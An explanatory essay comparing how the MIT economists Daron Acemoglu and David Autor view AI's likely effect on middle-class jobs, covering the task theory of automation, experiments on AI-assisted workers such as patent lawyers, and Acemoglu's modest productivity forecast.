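# Daron Acemoglu and David Autor on AI and middle-class jobs

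## What do Acemoglu and Autor share in their view of technology and jobs?

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who study how technology changes the work people do and what it pays. They use the same theory of technology and work, and they agree on most of what happened before artificial intelligence (AI). They differ on what AI might do for middle-class jobs, which are jobs with middling pay, such as skilled office and production work, that people without a four-year degree have long been able to get. These jobs have made up a shrinking share of employment in the United States since about 1980. Autor argues that AI could help to restore them, while Acemoglu expects AI, as companies now develop it, to do little for the workers who lost them. Commentators usually call Autor the optimist and Acemoglu the sceptic, which is a fair description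 of this disagreement.

Acemoglu is an Institute Professor, MIT's highest faculty rank, and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how institutions shape prosperity. Autor joined the MIT faculty in 1999 and is known for studies of how computers and Chinese imports affected American workers. He became head of the economics department on July 1, 2026, as Daniel (2026) reported in *David Autor named head of the Department of Economics*. The MIT Department of Economics profile *David Autor* also lists him as a visiting fellow at Google, which helped fund both of his 2024 papers discussed below. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson direct MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work.

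### The task theory

Acemoglu and Autor treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by either a person or a machine. A bookkeeper, for example, enters figures, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. Software might do only the first of these tasks.

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. Its immediate effect is displacement, meaning that firms need fewer workers for those tasks. But if the machine costs less than the worker, the product becomes cheaper. Customers then buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. New tasks also affect demand for labour. These are kinds of work that did not exist before and that require human skill. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, his regular co-author on automation, worked out how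 these effects combine. Automation always cuts labour's share of income, but it can raise or lower total demand for labour, because displacement reduces demand and cheaper production increases it. New tasks always raise both labour's share and total demand for labour.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the details. A lender handles 1,000 loan applications a month. Each takes ten hours of work at $20 an hour, and the lender charges $200, exactly what the work costs. Suppose that each 1% cut in price brings in 2% more applications. Software now does four of the ten hours of work.

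| Invented case | Software cost per application | Price | Applications a month | Hours of human work | Labour's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | none | $200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Expensive software | $70 | $190 | 1,100 | 6,600 | 63% |
| Cheap software | $10 | $130 | 1,700 | 10,200 | 92% |
| Expensive software plus a new service | $70 | $190 | 1,100 | 10,600 | 73% |

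The expensive software saves only $10 on each application, since the four hours of work it replaces used to cost $80. The price barely falls, so the lender attracts few new customers and needs about a third less labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, which is good enough for a firm to adopt but saves too little to create much work elsewhere. When the same software does the same tasks for $10, the price drops by 35% and the lender needs slightly more human work than at the start, though labour gets a smaller share of the revenue. In the last case, the software is expensive again, but the lender also sells something new, such as debt advice to people whose applications failed, which takes 4,000 hours of work a month.

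The result in the cheap-software case depends heavily on how many more loans customers want when the price falls. If a 1% price cut brought only 1% more applications, the hours would fall to 8,100. Farm work shrank in this way on a large scale. As Autor (2024) recounts in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, farming's share of US employment fell from about 35% in 1900 to about 1% in 2022. This happened because people don't eat many times more food when it gets cheaper, and jobs grew in other industries instead. The new hours also don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. The lender may not want a clerk who spent years checking payslips to give debt advice.

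Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give a compact version of the theory. With one kind of worker, output is Y = C^(1−α) × L^α, where C is computing power, L is labour and α is the share of tasks that still need people. One more hour of work adds αY/L to output, which in a competitive market is also the wage. Automation lowers α and raises Y, so the wage may rise or fall; new tasks raise α again. As long as α stays above zero, more computing power makes each hour of work more valuable, because people remain a bottleneck. If machines could do every task, an extra hour of work would be worth only the computing power it saved, however rich the economy became.

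The theory grew out of research on computers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed that computers replace people in routine tasks, which are those a programmer can write down as explicit rules. Adding up a column of figures is routine, as is fastening the same bolt in the same place all day. Drafting a legal argument is not routine, nor is cleaning hotel rooms, since each room is messy in a different way. They found that routine work shrank most where computers spread fastest, while work that involved solving problems and dealing with people grew.

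Acemoglu and Autor turned the idea into a general model in 2011, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*. Until then, economists had mostly used models with two groups, workers with and without a college education, in which technology made one or both groups more productive. These models implied that progress should not lower anyone's real wage, but the real wages of American men without degrees had fallen. Acemoglu and Autor used three skill groups and a range of tasks from simple to complex. Each group does the tasks at which it is relatively best, and machines can take over tasks from any group. If machines take over the middle of the range, the middle group's pay falls relative to the other groups' pay, and its members move into simpler and more complex tasks.

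### How computers hollowed out middle-class jobs

That is roughly what happened in the United States. Industrial firms needed large numbers of machinists, typists, bookkeepers and telephone operators, and the spread of high schools supplied people who could read instructions and do sums. According to Autor, these workers mastered tools and followed rules, and employers rarely wanted them to use their own judgment. This left them unusually exposed once computers could also follow rules, and do so more and more cheaply.

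Managers, doctors, lawyers and engineers fared better. They rely on judgment that nobody can fully write down, which limits how much of their work can be programmed. Economists call this limit Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. With computers, these professionals got information faster but still made the decisions themselves. The earnings of college graduates rose steeply, and those of people with graduate degrees rose even more steeply.

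Cleaners, cooks, carers and guards also do work that programmers could not reduce to rules. But most adults can learn this work quickly, so it pays little. Computers also held down pay in these jobs, because people who would once have become clerks or machinists competed for them instead.

The best-known estimate of how much automation contributed to inequality comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, and estimated how much of each group's work lay in routine tasks in industries that were automating quickly. The groups with the most displacement had the worst wage growth. In Robohub's *Automation drives income inequality*, a reprint of an MIT article, Acemoglu says automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the change in inequality between groups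 from 1980 to about 2016. This estimate covers the gap between, say, young men without degrees and older women with them, but leaves out differences in pay within each group.

Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who has often written with Autor, puts more weight on schooling. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) calculates that average schooling rose by nearly 0.8 years per decade among Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but only 0.27 years per decade among those born between 1951 and 1993. Employers' demand for graduates kept growing while growth in the supply slowed, so the gap between graduates' pay and other workers' pay widened. Katz attributes 75% of the rise in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 to rising returns to education, but only 33% of the rise from 2000 to 2023.

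These percentages overlap with Acemoglu and Restrepo's and don't directly compete with them, because automation is one reason employers wanted more graduates. Katz's account is still a useful check on the task theory, since the same computers would probably have led to a smaller pay gap if education had grown faster. By Katz's figures, the pay advantage of college graduates has been flat since 2015, and overall wage inequality has narrowed a little from a very high level.

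### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

If automation were the only force affecting jobs, people would have run out of work long ago. Economists had supposed that new tasks replaced the lost work, but hardly anyone had measured those tasks directly. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured them using the index that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the job titles people write on their forms. The bureau adds a title once enough people report it. The 1950 edition added "airplane designer", and the 2010 edition added wind turbine technicians and sommeliers. By comparing editions over eight decades, the team estimated that roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

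The 60% figure is approximate because the Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each title. The team assumed that within an occupation, new titles have as many workers on average as old ones. When they checked this method against the complete 1940 census, employment in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one, so the method may overstate new work where new titles are most common. A new title can also reflect only a modest change in the work, as with a solar electrician, who is an electrician with some extra knowledge.

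For middle-class jobs, where new work appeared matters more than how much there was. Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across occupations much as existing work was, with plenty in factories and offices. After 1980, new work in construction, transport, production and clerical jobs fell sharply. For college-educated workers, new professional jobs fully offset the decline. For workers without a college education, new jobs were mostly in low-paid personal and health services, with a modest increase in professional ones. Middle-class work shrank partly because machines took over old tasks and partly because fewer new tasks appeared there.

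Autor and colleagues also looked for the causes by comparing the text of US patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. An automatic mail-processing machine, for example, matched the work of mail handlers, while the team's algorithm linked a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails to the output of nail technicians and similar workers. Although the same occupations tend to attract both kinds of patent, augmentation patents predicted new job titles and growing employment, while automation patents predicted no new titles and shrinking employment. The results held when the team used only the variation in patenting that stemmed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations simply attracted inventors.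 The damage from automation also seems to have increased since 1980 without a matching increase in the gains from augmentation, though the team warns that its measures are too rough to settle this.

New work tends to pay well, at least for a time. The Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), which summarises a follow-up by the same team, reports that people in new jobs earn more than similar people in older ones, and that the advantage fades as more workers learn the skills. This fits Autor's view that expertise, the knowledge or competence needed for a task, earns higher pay when it is both necessary and scarce. The pay premium for new work is four times larger when the work is linked to technology than when it is not. The follow-up uses workers' own descriptions of their jobs and finds that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. *New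 Frontiers* counts from 1940, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the 18% figure suggests that new work builds up slowly.

Acemoglu interprets the recent record the same way. From industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, fewer new tasks arrived and productivity grew less than before. Neither economist thinks displacement and new tasks must balance, and Autor writes that no economic law makes them equal. Both think the outcome depends on which uses of technology inventors and firms choose to develop, and above all on whether those uses replace workers or make them more capable.

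AI learns from examples and does not need explicit rules, so it can take on some of the non-routine tasks that protected professionals from earlier software. Autor thinks AI could therefore reverse the computer's effect on jobs. He calls it an "inversion technology" that could let people without elite credentials do part of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and professors, though he presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. His 2026 slides add another effect to the task theory, levelling, in which a tool narrows the performance gap between less and more expert workers who both use it. Acemoglu expects something closer to a repeat of the computer's history, with firms using AI mainly to replace workers, for modest savings and with few new tasks to follow. The theory they share is compatible with either outcome.

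## How could AI rebuild middle-class jobs, in Autor's account, and what have experiments found?

Autor begins his 2024 essay by comparing air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make quick decisions to prevent collisions, and their mistakes can be fatal. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 a year and the median crossing guard $33,380. Controllers need years of education and practice on the job, while most US states require no formal training for crossing guards. A town short of crossing guards could use controllers, but an airport short of controllers could not use crossing guards. The pay gap has changed little since 2022. *Expertise* (2026), a set of lecture slides by Autor and his MIT colleague Neil Thompson, gives median earnings of $137,380 for controllers and $36,370 for crossing guards.

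Computers left the important decisions in medicine, law and management to highly educated experts. Autor thinks AI could help other people make some of them, and he expects it mainly to "advise, coach and alert" people as they decide. With that help, someone with part of a doctor's training could do part of a doctor's work. These workers would earn more than before, and patients would pay less because more people could do the work. Autor cites an estimate that, relative to household incomes, US prices rose by around 200% for healthcare and 600% for education over four decades. He attributes part of this to the cost of elite experts.

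Employers could also need fewer workers if each one is more productive. Autor accepts that this will happen in some fields, but he thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless. He also expects ageing rich countries to face a shortage of workers before a shortage of jobs.

### Nurse practitioners

Autor's main example, the nurse practitioner, does not involve AI. Nurse practitioners are US registered nurses with an additional master's degree. They interpret tests, diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, tasks that only physicians could once do. Their number rose from about 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, when their median salary was $125,900. Forecasters expected their number to grow by around 40% over the following decade.

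In the early 1960s, a group of nurses and doctors saw that primary care physicians were becoming scarce and that registered nurses could do more than their jobs allowed. They created the occupation of nurse practitioner by setting up training programmes and a system of certification. They also had to change the rules on who may practise medicine, which the American Medical Association, the physicians' main lobby, opposed. Autor calls this battle "perhaps never-ending". Electronic records also helped by giving nurse practitioners fuller information on their patients, and Autor suggests that AI could now support them in a wider range of care.

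The growth of nurse practitioners is good evidence that expert work can move to another occupation on a large scale and still pay well, but weaker evidence that it can reach the clerks and machinists whom computers displaced. Nurse practitioners have a master's degree and earn far more than the typical worker, whereas about 60% of American adults have no bachelor's degree. To reach those adults, expert work would have to shift several more times to occupations that require less education. Each shift would need its own training and probably face its own opponents. AI could help with the training, but only legislators and regulators can change licensing rules.

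Autor argues that workers need a foundation of relevant training before AI can help them do expert work. His example is a video on how to replace an old fuse box. An electrician can make good use of it, but an amateur who discovers halfway through that the fuse box at home differs from the one on the screen risks a shock or a fire. Similarly, an experienced medical worker might learn to use an unfamiliar catheter with guidance from AI, but an untrained adult would not know what to do if something went wrong.

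Autor also presents his thesis as a claim about what is attainable, and compares AI with nuclear fission. North Korea has nuclear weapons but no civilian nuclear power plants, while Japan has dozens of plants and no weapons. He thinks the effects of AI will also depend on how firms, governments and other organisations choose to use it. This makes the thesis hard to refute, because if middle-class jobs fail to recover, he can answer that societies chose badly. Experiments can at least test whether AI enables less expert people to do more expert work, which the rest of the thesis depends on.

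### What people can do with AI

Autor cited three early experiments in support. Peng and colleagues found that programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding aid, finished a set task about 56% faster than programmers without it. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of a group of professionals for writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the weakest writers among them did about as well as the median writer without ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-service agents became about 14% more productive when an AI system suggested replies, and that novices gained most. Leigh (2026) reports in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that the average gain was 15% in the final version of that study, and that agents with two months' experience matched those with six months'.

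In a fourth experiment, by contrast, radiologists' diagnoses did not improve when Agarwal and colleagues gave them the predictions of an AI system that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists. They often overruled the system's confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor concludes that radiologists need training in how to use AI. A hospital manager might instead conclude that the system should read some scans alone, which would save the hospital money but do less to help its radiologists.

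All four studies compared people within an occupation or with broadly similar qualifications, but the middle-class question is about people with different amounts of schooling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, compared such people in an experiment in Argentina in late 2025. They recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school but less than half of any further degree, and the more educated group had finished more than half of one. Each person received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Randomly selected participants could use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

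Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD, which shrank the gap to 0.139 SD, about a quarter of its original size.

This is the most direct support so far for Autor's idea, though the task took about 20 minutes and required no specialist knowledge, whereas a nurse who takes over a doctor's decisions needs a great deal. Cruces and colleagues then asked everyone questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did 0.171 standard deviations better than those who had not, so it had not stopped them from understanding the problem. They remained 0.200 standard deviations behind the more educated people who had used it. Because the questions came straight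 after the task, the result provides little evidence about lasting skill.

AI also does not always narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. In their review of other research, Cruces and colleagues describe a trial with 758 management consultants in which AI improved the work of weaker performers by about 43% and of stronger performers by 17%. But in a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, because strong performers gained and weak ones lost. Data on more than 160,000 software developers also showed gains mainly among the experienced. One plausible reason is that novices benefit most when AI can supply something close to a finished answer, whereas entrepreneurs have to judge which advice to follow.

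Trials like these also cannot show whether employers would replace workers with AI. In the Argentine experiment, every participant was given the task, but a real employer could give it to AI and hire neither group. Cruces and colleagues acknowledge that the effects on jobs and pay depend on factors outside their study, including how firms assign tasks.

### What patent lawyers learned

Most of these experiments measured only what people could do with the tool, but Autor's latest also measured what they could do without it after months of use. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms over three months. Patent lawyers write claims, the sentences that define what an invention's owner can stop others from copying. An unnecessary "must" or "essential" can narrow that protection, and junior lawyers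 normally need years of supervised practice to learn to avoid such mistakes.

Park (2026) describes the experiment's design in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary in Korean. The researchers randomly gave 90 lawyers access to InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool that could revise passages, insert new ones and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 worked without generative AI writing tools until the study ended. After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional invention, and those with InFlow could use it. On the second occasion, all of them also corrected a patent draft full of errors without AI, a task lawyers call redlining. Two patent attorneys from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used the tool.

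| Task | AI allowed? | Lawyers who finished (no InFlow / InFlow) | Advantage of the InFlow group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 10 days | InFlow group only | 35 / 70 | 0.34 SD |
| Draft, 90 days | InFlow group only | 31 / 67 | 0.38 SD |
| Redlining, 90 days | Nobody | 29 / 62 | 0.45 SD for seniors; none on average for juniors |

An advantage of 0.34 SD is equivalent to a rise of about 10 percentile points among the lawyers without InFlow. Juniors, whom the researchers defined as lawyers with less than seven years' experience, improved their drafts more than seniors did. In the redlining task, however, only the seniors who had used InFlow did better than their counterparts. The juniors' scores spread out, with more strong results and more weak ones, as Autor and Rodchenko report in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*

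Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*. The junior lawyers' drafts moved closer to the seniors' with the tool, but the seniors had pulled further ahead when working without it. Autor thinks this is because only lawyers who already had a mental model of the work could use AI to build on it.

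That fits the condition he set in 2024, but people acquire the foundation partly by doing beginners' work, which is often the easiest work to give to AI. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, *The AI Expertise Paradox* replies to Autor that judgment comes from "productive struggle" and that AI may remove the occasions for it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study that followed 20 professionals, shows how this might happen. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied the output or handed over the work. The methods that preserved understanding also tended to leave less of the task finished, so a junior with a deadline has a reason to avoid them.

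The result for junior lawyers is uncertain, however, because only 24 completed the redlining task, and only seven of them had worked without InFlow. With so few people, one or two unusual lawyers could hide a real gain or loss. The study was also smaller than planned, as its registration (Autor 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*) allowed for up to 350 participants.

Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full protocol. Nearly a third of each group left early. The similar rates are reassuring, but the groups may still have lost different kinds of people. For example, if lawyers who found InFlow unhelpful were more likely to leave, the results would make it look better than it was.

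Lichtenberg notes that Google ran the study and paid its direct costs, that all six of Autor's co-authors are Google employees, and that the law firms draft patents for Google. Google's in-house lawyers helped write the grading criteria. According to the registration, the researchers made the InFlow group twice as large as the other group partly to meet Google's targets for attracting users. Google representatives told Fortune that the paper was independent research by Autor. Blind grading protects somewhat against bias, and a company that wants to sell AI to law firms is unlikely to have wanted the result for juniors.

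### Would expert work still pay well?

Autor's plan would make expertise less scarce, but expertise earns high pay only while it is scarce. In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson work out when automation raises or lowers pay within an occupation. If machines take over the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If machines take over the harder tasks, more people qualify and pay falls, though employment may grow.

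Their example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs, with opposite effects on pay and employment, depending on which tasks remained. Accounting clerks lost simpler work, such as data entry, and kept the problems that required knowledge of accounts. Their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their job, so their pay fell and their numbers grew.

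To illustrate Autor's plan with invented figures, suppose that specialists earn $80 an hour for interpreting a medical test, and nurses earn $40 an hour for their usual work. If AI enables trained nurses to interpret the test and the rate for this work settles at $55, the nurses gain $15 an hour, the specialists lose $25 and patients pay less. But if the AI improves until anyone can do the work after a day's training, the rate will fall towards a crossing guard's pay, and the nurses will lose their gain.

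Autor's plan therefore works only if AI opens expert work to many more people but not to everyone. Nurse practitioners suggest that this is possible, since they earned a median of $125,900 even after their number had nearly tripled. Demand for medical care was growing, though, and the required master's degree limited entry. Licensing rules can thus keep newcomers out of a profession but also protect the pay of those who get in. London's cab drivers, by contrast, spend years memorising the city's streets, and Autor acknowledges that navigation apps have made this main skill economically superfluous. He considers a general loss of this kind, in which people have only undifferentiated labour to sell, a greater danger than mass unemployment.

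### How the 2024 premises have aged

Autor doubted that robots would soon do physical work in unpredictable places, citing the failure of leading technology companies to deliver driverless cars. That evidence is out of date. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in US cities. They still had trouble with the kind of surprise Autor described, and California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure. But his wider point about electricians and nurses does not depend on cars, because an electrician has to handle objects that a car mostly has to avoid touching.

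The premise that AI will mainly advise people has held up less well, especially in software. In 2023, Copilot suggested code while a programmer wrote it. In late 2026, coding agents write and test programs from an instruction, often finishing work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Patent law may be moving the same way. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta say in Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patents drafted by AI to those drafted by people. Both companies develop AI, so their lawyers are not neutral sources.

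In Autor's account, newcomers would do expert work themselves, with AI as their adviser. If an AI agent does the work instead, people will still need expertise to direct and review it, and employers will mostly want those who can find its mistakes. The redlining task measured something close to that skill, and junior lawyers who had used AI for three months did no better on average than those who had not.

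## Why does Acemoglu expect AI on its present course to do little for these workers?

Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity only modestly over a decade and to hurt many workers. The two are compatible because, in the task theory, small savings are part of the harm. The lender's "so-so" software, for example, saved too little to attract many new customers and left the lender needing a third less labour.

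Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made the historical case in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). The "productivity bandwagon" is their name for the belief that better technology raises productivity and that wages then follow. In *Rebalancing AI* (2023), an article with the same thesis, they argue that higher productivity does not have to increase demand for workers. Firms hire when one more worker would add to output, and high output per worker does not mean that one more would. An almost fully automatic factory with a single guard has enormous output per worker but no reason to hire a second guard. In Britain's early industrial revolution, textile output soared for decades while most workers' real wages barely rose. Wages grew faster later, when industries such as the railways needed many new kinds of worker and unions gained strength.

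### The 2024 calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated the size of AI's "modest" effect on total factor productivity (TFP, output per combined unit of labour and capital). He used a standard result called Hulten's theorem, under which TFP rises by the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI cut the cost of a tenth of the economy's tasks by 20%, TFP would rise by 2%.

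Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had rated which tasks language models could speed up. From their ratings, Acemoglu calculated that these exposed tasks make up 19.9% of the economy. Many of them would cost more to automate than firms would save. A study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues suggested that automating 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu put the saving on each task at 27% of labour costs, the average from two experiments described above, Noy and Zhang's on writing and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's on customer service. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

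| Case | Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Saving in total cost | Ten-year TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice as many tasks exposed | 39.8% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Twice the share worth automating | 19.9% | 46% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Twice the saving | 19.9% | 23% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| All three doubled | 39.8% | 46% | 28.9% | 5.3% |

The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and doubling all three raises it eightfold. The first row also shows how AI can affect nearly one in twenty tasks yet make the economy less than 1% more productive, as Acemoglu claims.

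Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high. The experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is clear, whereas much real work depends on context and has no agreed measure of a good result. He lowered the estimate to about 0.53% to allow for these harder tasks. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP because firms would also invest in equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate of the GDP gain at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, so AI would add at most about half a year of ordinary growth over a decade.

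The calculation leaves out some ways in which AI could raise output. Acemoglu distinguishes four channels, according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 0.66% covers two of them, automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they already do. It excludes improvements to machines in tasks that firms have already automated, and the creation of new tasks. Acemoglu also assumed that AI's contributions to science would have little economic effect within ten years. He told MIT that nobody yet knows where new tasks will come from. That was a fair reason to leave them out of a 2024 forecast, but the result is an estimate of savings on existing work and could miss most of the gain if AI turns out to be mainly a tool for invention.

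### How levelling can raise inequality

Autor's hope rests partly on experiments in which AI helped less expert workers most. Acemoglu argues in his paper that this benefit may not carry over to pay. He shows that inequality can rise even when AI makes less skilled workers more productive, if they keep doing the same tasks.

Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a week (the figures here are invented). Each claim takes an hour from a clerk, who earns $20, and an hour from an adjuster, who earns $40 and decides what to pay. AI now lets clerks do their part in half an hour, and novice clerks become as fast as experienced ones. A claim costs $50 to handle instead of $60, so the insurer lowers its prices a little and attracts 10% more business. It now needs 1,100 hours a week from adjusters, up from 1,000, but only 550 from clerks. Clerks compete for fewer hours while the insurer has to find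 more adjusters, so the pay gap between the two jobs is likely to widen. Researchers running an experiment only on the clerks would see novices catch up with experienced colleagues, but not the effect on pay between the two jobs.

The outcome depends on demand. If the lower price doubled the number of claims, the clerks would keep all their hours. Autor thinks demand for healthcare and education is large enough for something like this, and he may be right about those fields. He also wants less credentialed workers to take on more expert tasks, as nurse practitioners did. In the insurance example, that would mean training clerks to settle the simpler claims themselves. Acemoglu's result assumes that no new tasks open up for these workers. His argument therefore doesn't rule out Autor's plan, but it does rule out one of the easier ways to achieve it, in which AI raises clerks' pay just by making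 them better at their current job.

Acemoglu also estimated how AI would affect different groups of American workers. He predicted that it would raise inequality less than past automation had, because the tasks exposed to AI are spread more evenly across groups than the tasks earlier machines took over. But he found no evidence that AI would reduce inequality in pay. He also expected the gap between income from capital and income from labour to widen, since owners of software and machines would collect some of what workers used to earn.

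### Why he thinks industry favours automation

In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (The Atlantic, 2026), Acemoglu argues that AI need not repeat the effects of earlier digital technology if developers change course. He begins his explanation of the present course with incentives.

One of these is tax. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a firm can pay a worker $80 for a task or use software that costs $90. Without taxes, it would keep the worker. A 25% tax raises the cost of the worker to $100, while a 5% tax raises the cost of the software to $94.50, so the firm automates even though the software costs more before tax. This difference in tax rates could lead to some "so-so" automation.

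Acemoglu gave further reasons in a July 2026 essay for *The Humanist Review of AI*, a quarterly that Microsoft AI funds, according to The Library Project's *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01* (2026). Large technology companies make their money from corporate software and advertising, and neither business has led them to build tools for workers. A few of these companies dominate the industry, making it hard for newcomers to try another model. As IANS reports in *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026), Acemoglu thinks businesses plan around automation because they expect technology companies to offer nothing else, and technology companies see those plans and conclude there is no large market for anything else.

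He also blames the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work. In Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, he argues that human and machine intelligence are too different for it to make sense for AI to imitate people. People learn from a few examples, by trial and error and by watching one another, while AI models find patterns in vast amounts of data. Acemoglu compares people and AI to Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, who founded Apple together and would have achieved less if either had tried to replace the other. He thinks technology leaders pursue imitation partly because they underrate what ordinary workers can do.

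These reasons are plausible, but Acemoglu does not measure how much each one matters. Firms would want to cut costs under any tax code. A company that built a machine able to do most human work could also make enormous profits, so investors who think this is achievable have a reason to fund it whatever their ideology.

### The forecast against evidence from 2025 and 2026

In the July 2026 essay, Acemoglu again expects AI to replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He gets this figure from a simplified version of the 2024 calculation. He thinks that by the end of the 2020s AI should be able to automate simple office and mental tasks that make up about 20% of the economy's work, and that firms will automate about a quarter of those tasks within the decade. In a June interview with Fortune (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*), he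 still estimates the ten-year TFP gain at about 0.55%.

In the essay, Acemoglu concedes that models have improved much faster than he expected, but he keeps his forecast because he thinks firms adopt technology slowly. London and New York had central power stations by 1881, but in the 1920s only about half of factories and homes used electricity. He also describes injuring both arms in 1997 and starting to dictate to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, software that already recognised nearly 95% of words. He expected rapid progress. Instead, the company's buyer went bankrupt, a later owner turned to medical and business customers, and in his view dictation on personal computers is only slightly better today than in 2000. Even a 1% error rate means a user has to check every message. The story shows that a good technology can lack good products for years, though one unlucky company is weak evidence about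 an industry that is now spending far more.

His doubts about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, now look less convincing. In *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I. Human Work Force*, a round-table discussion, he called it "very unrealistic" that agents would do much of the work while people supervised. MIT Technology Review's *AI agents are not your coworkers* quotes him as saying that selling agents as replacements for people is "a losing proposition". In software, people already supervise agents that do much of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. AI developers adopt the technology unusually eagerly, and most firms lag far behind them. But agents could raise all three inputs to the 2024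 calculation, since they can do more kinds of task, need less adaptation to each one and save more time. If all three doubled, AI alone would add about half a percentage point a year to TFP growth.

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use these records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month through June 2026. They find no widespread job loss. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%.

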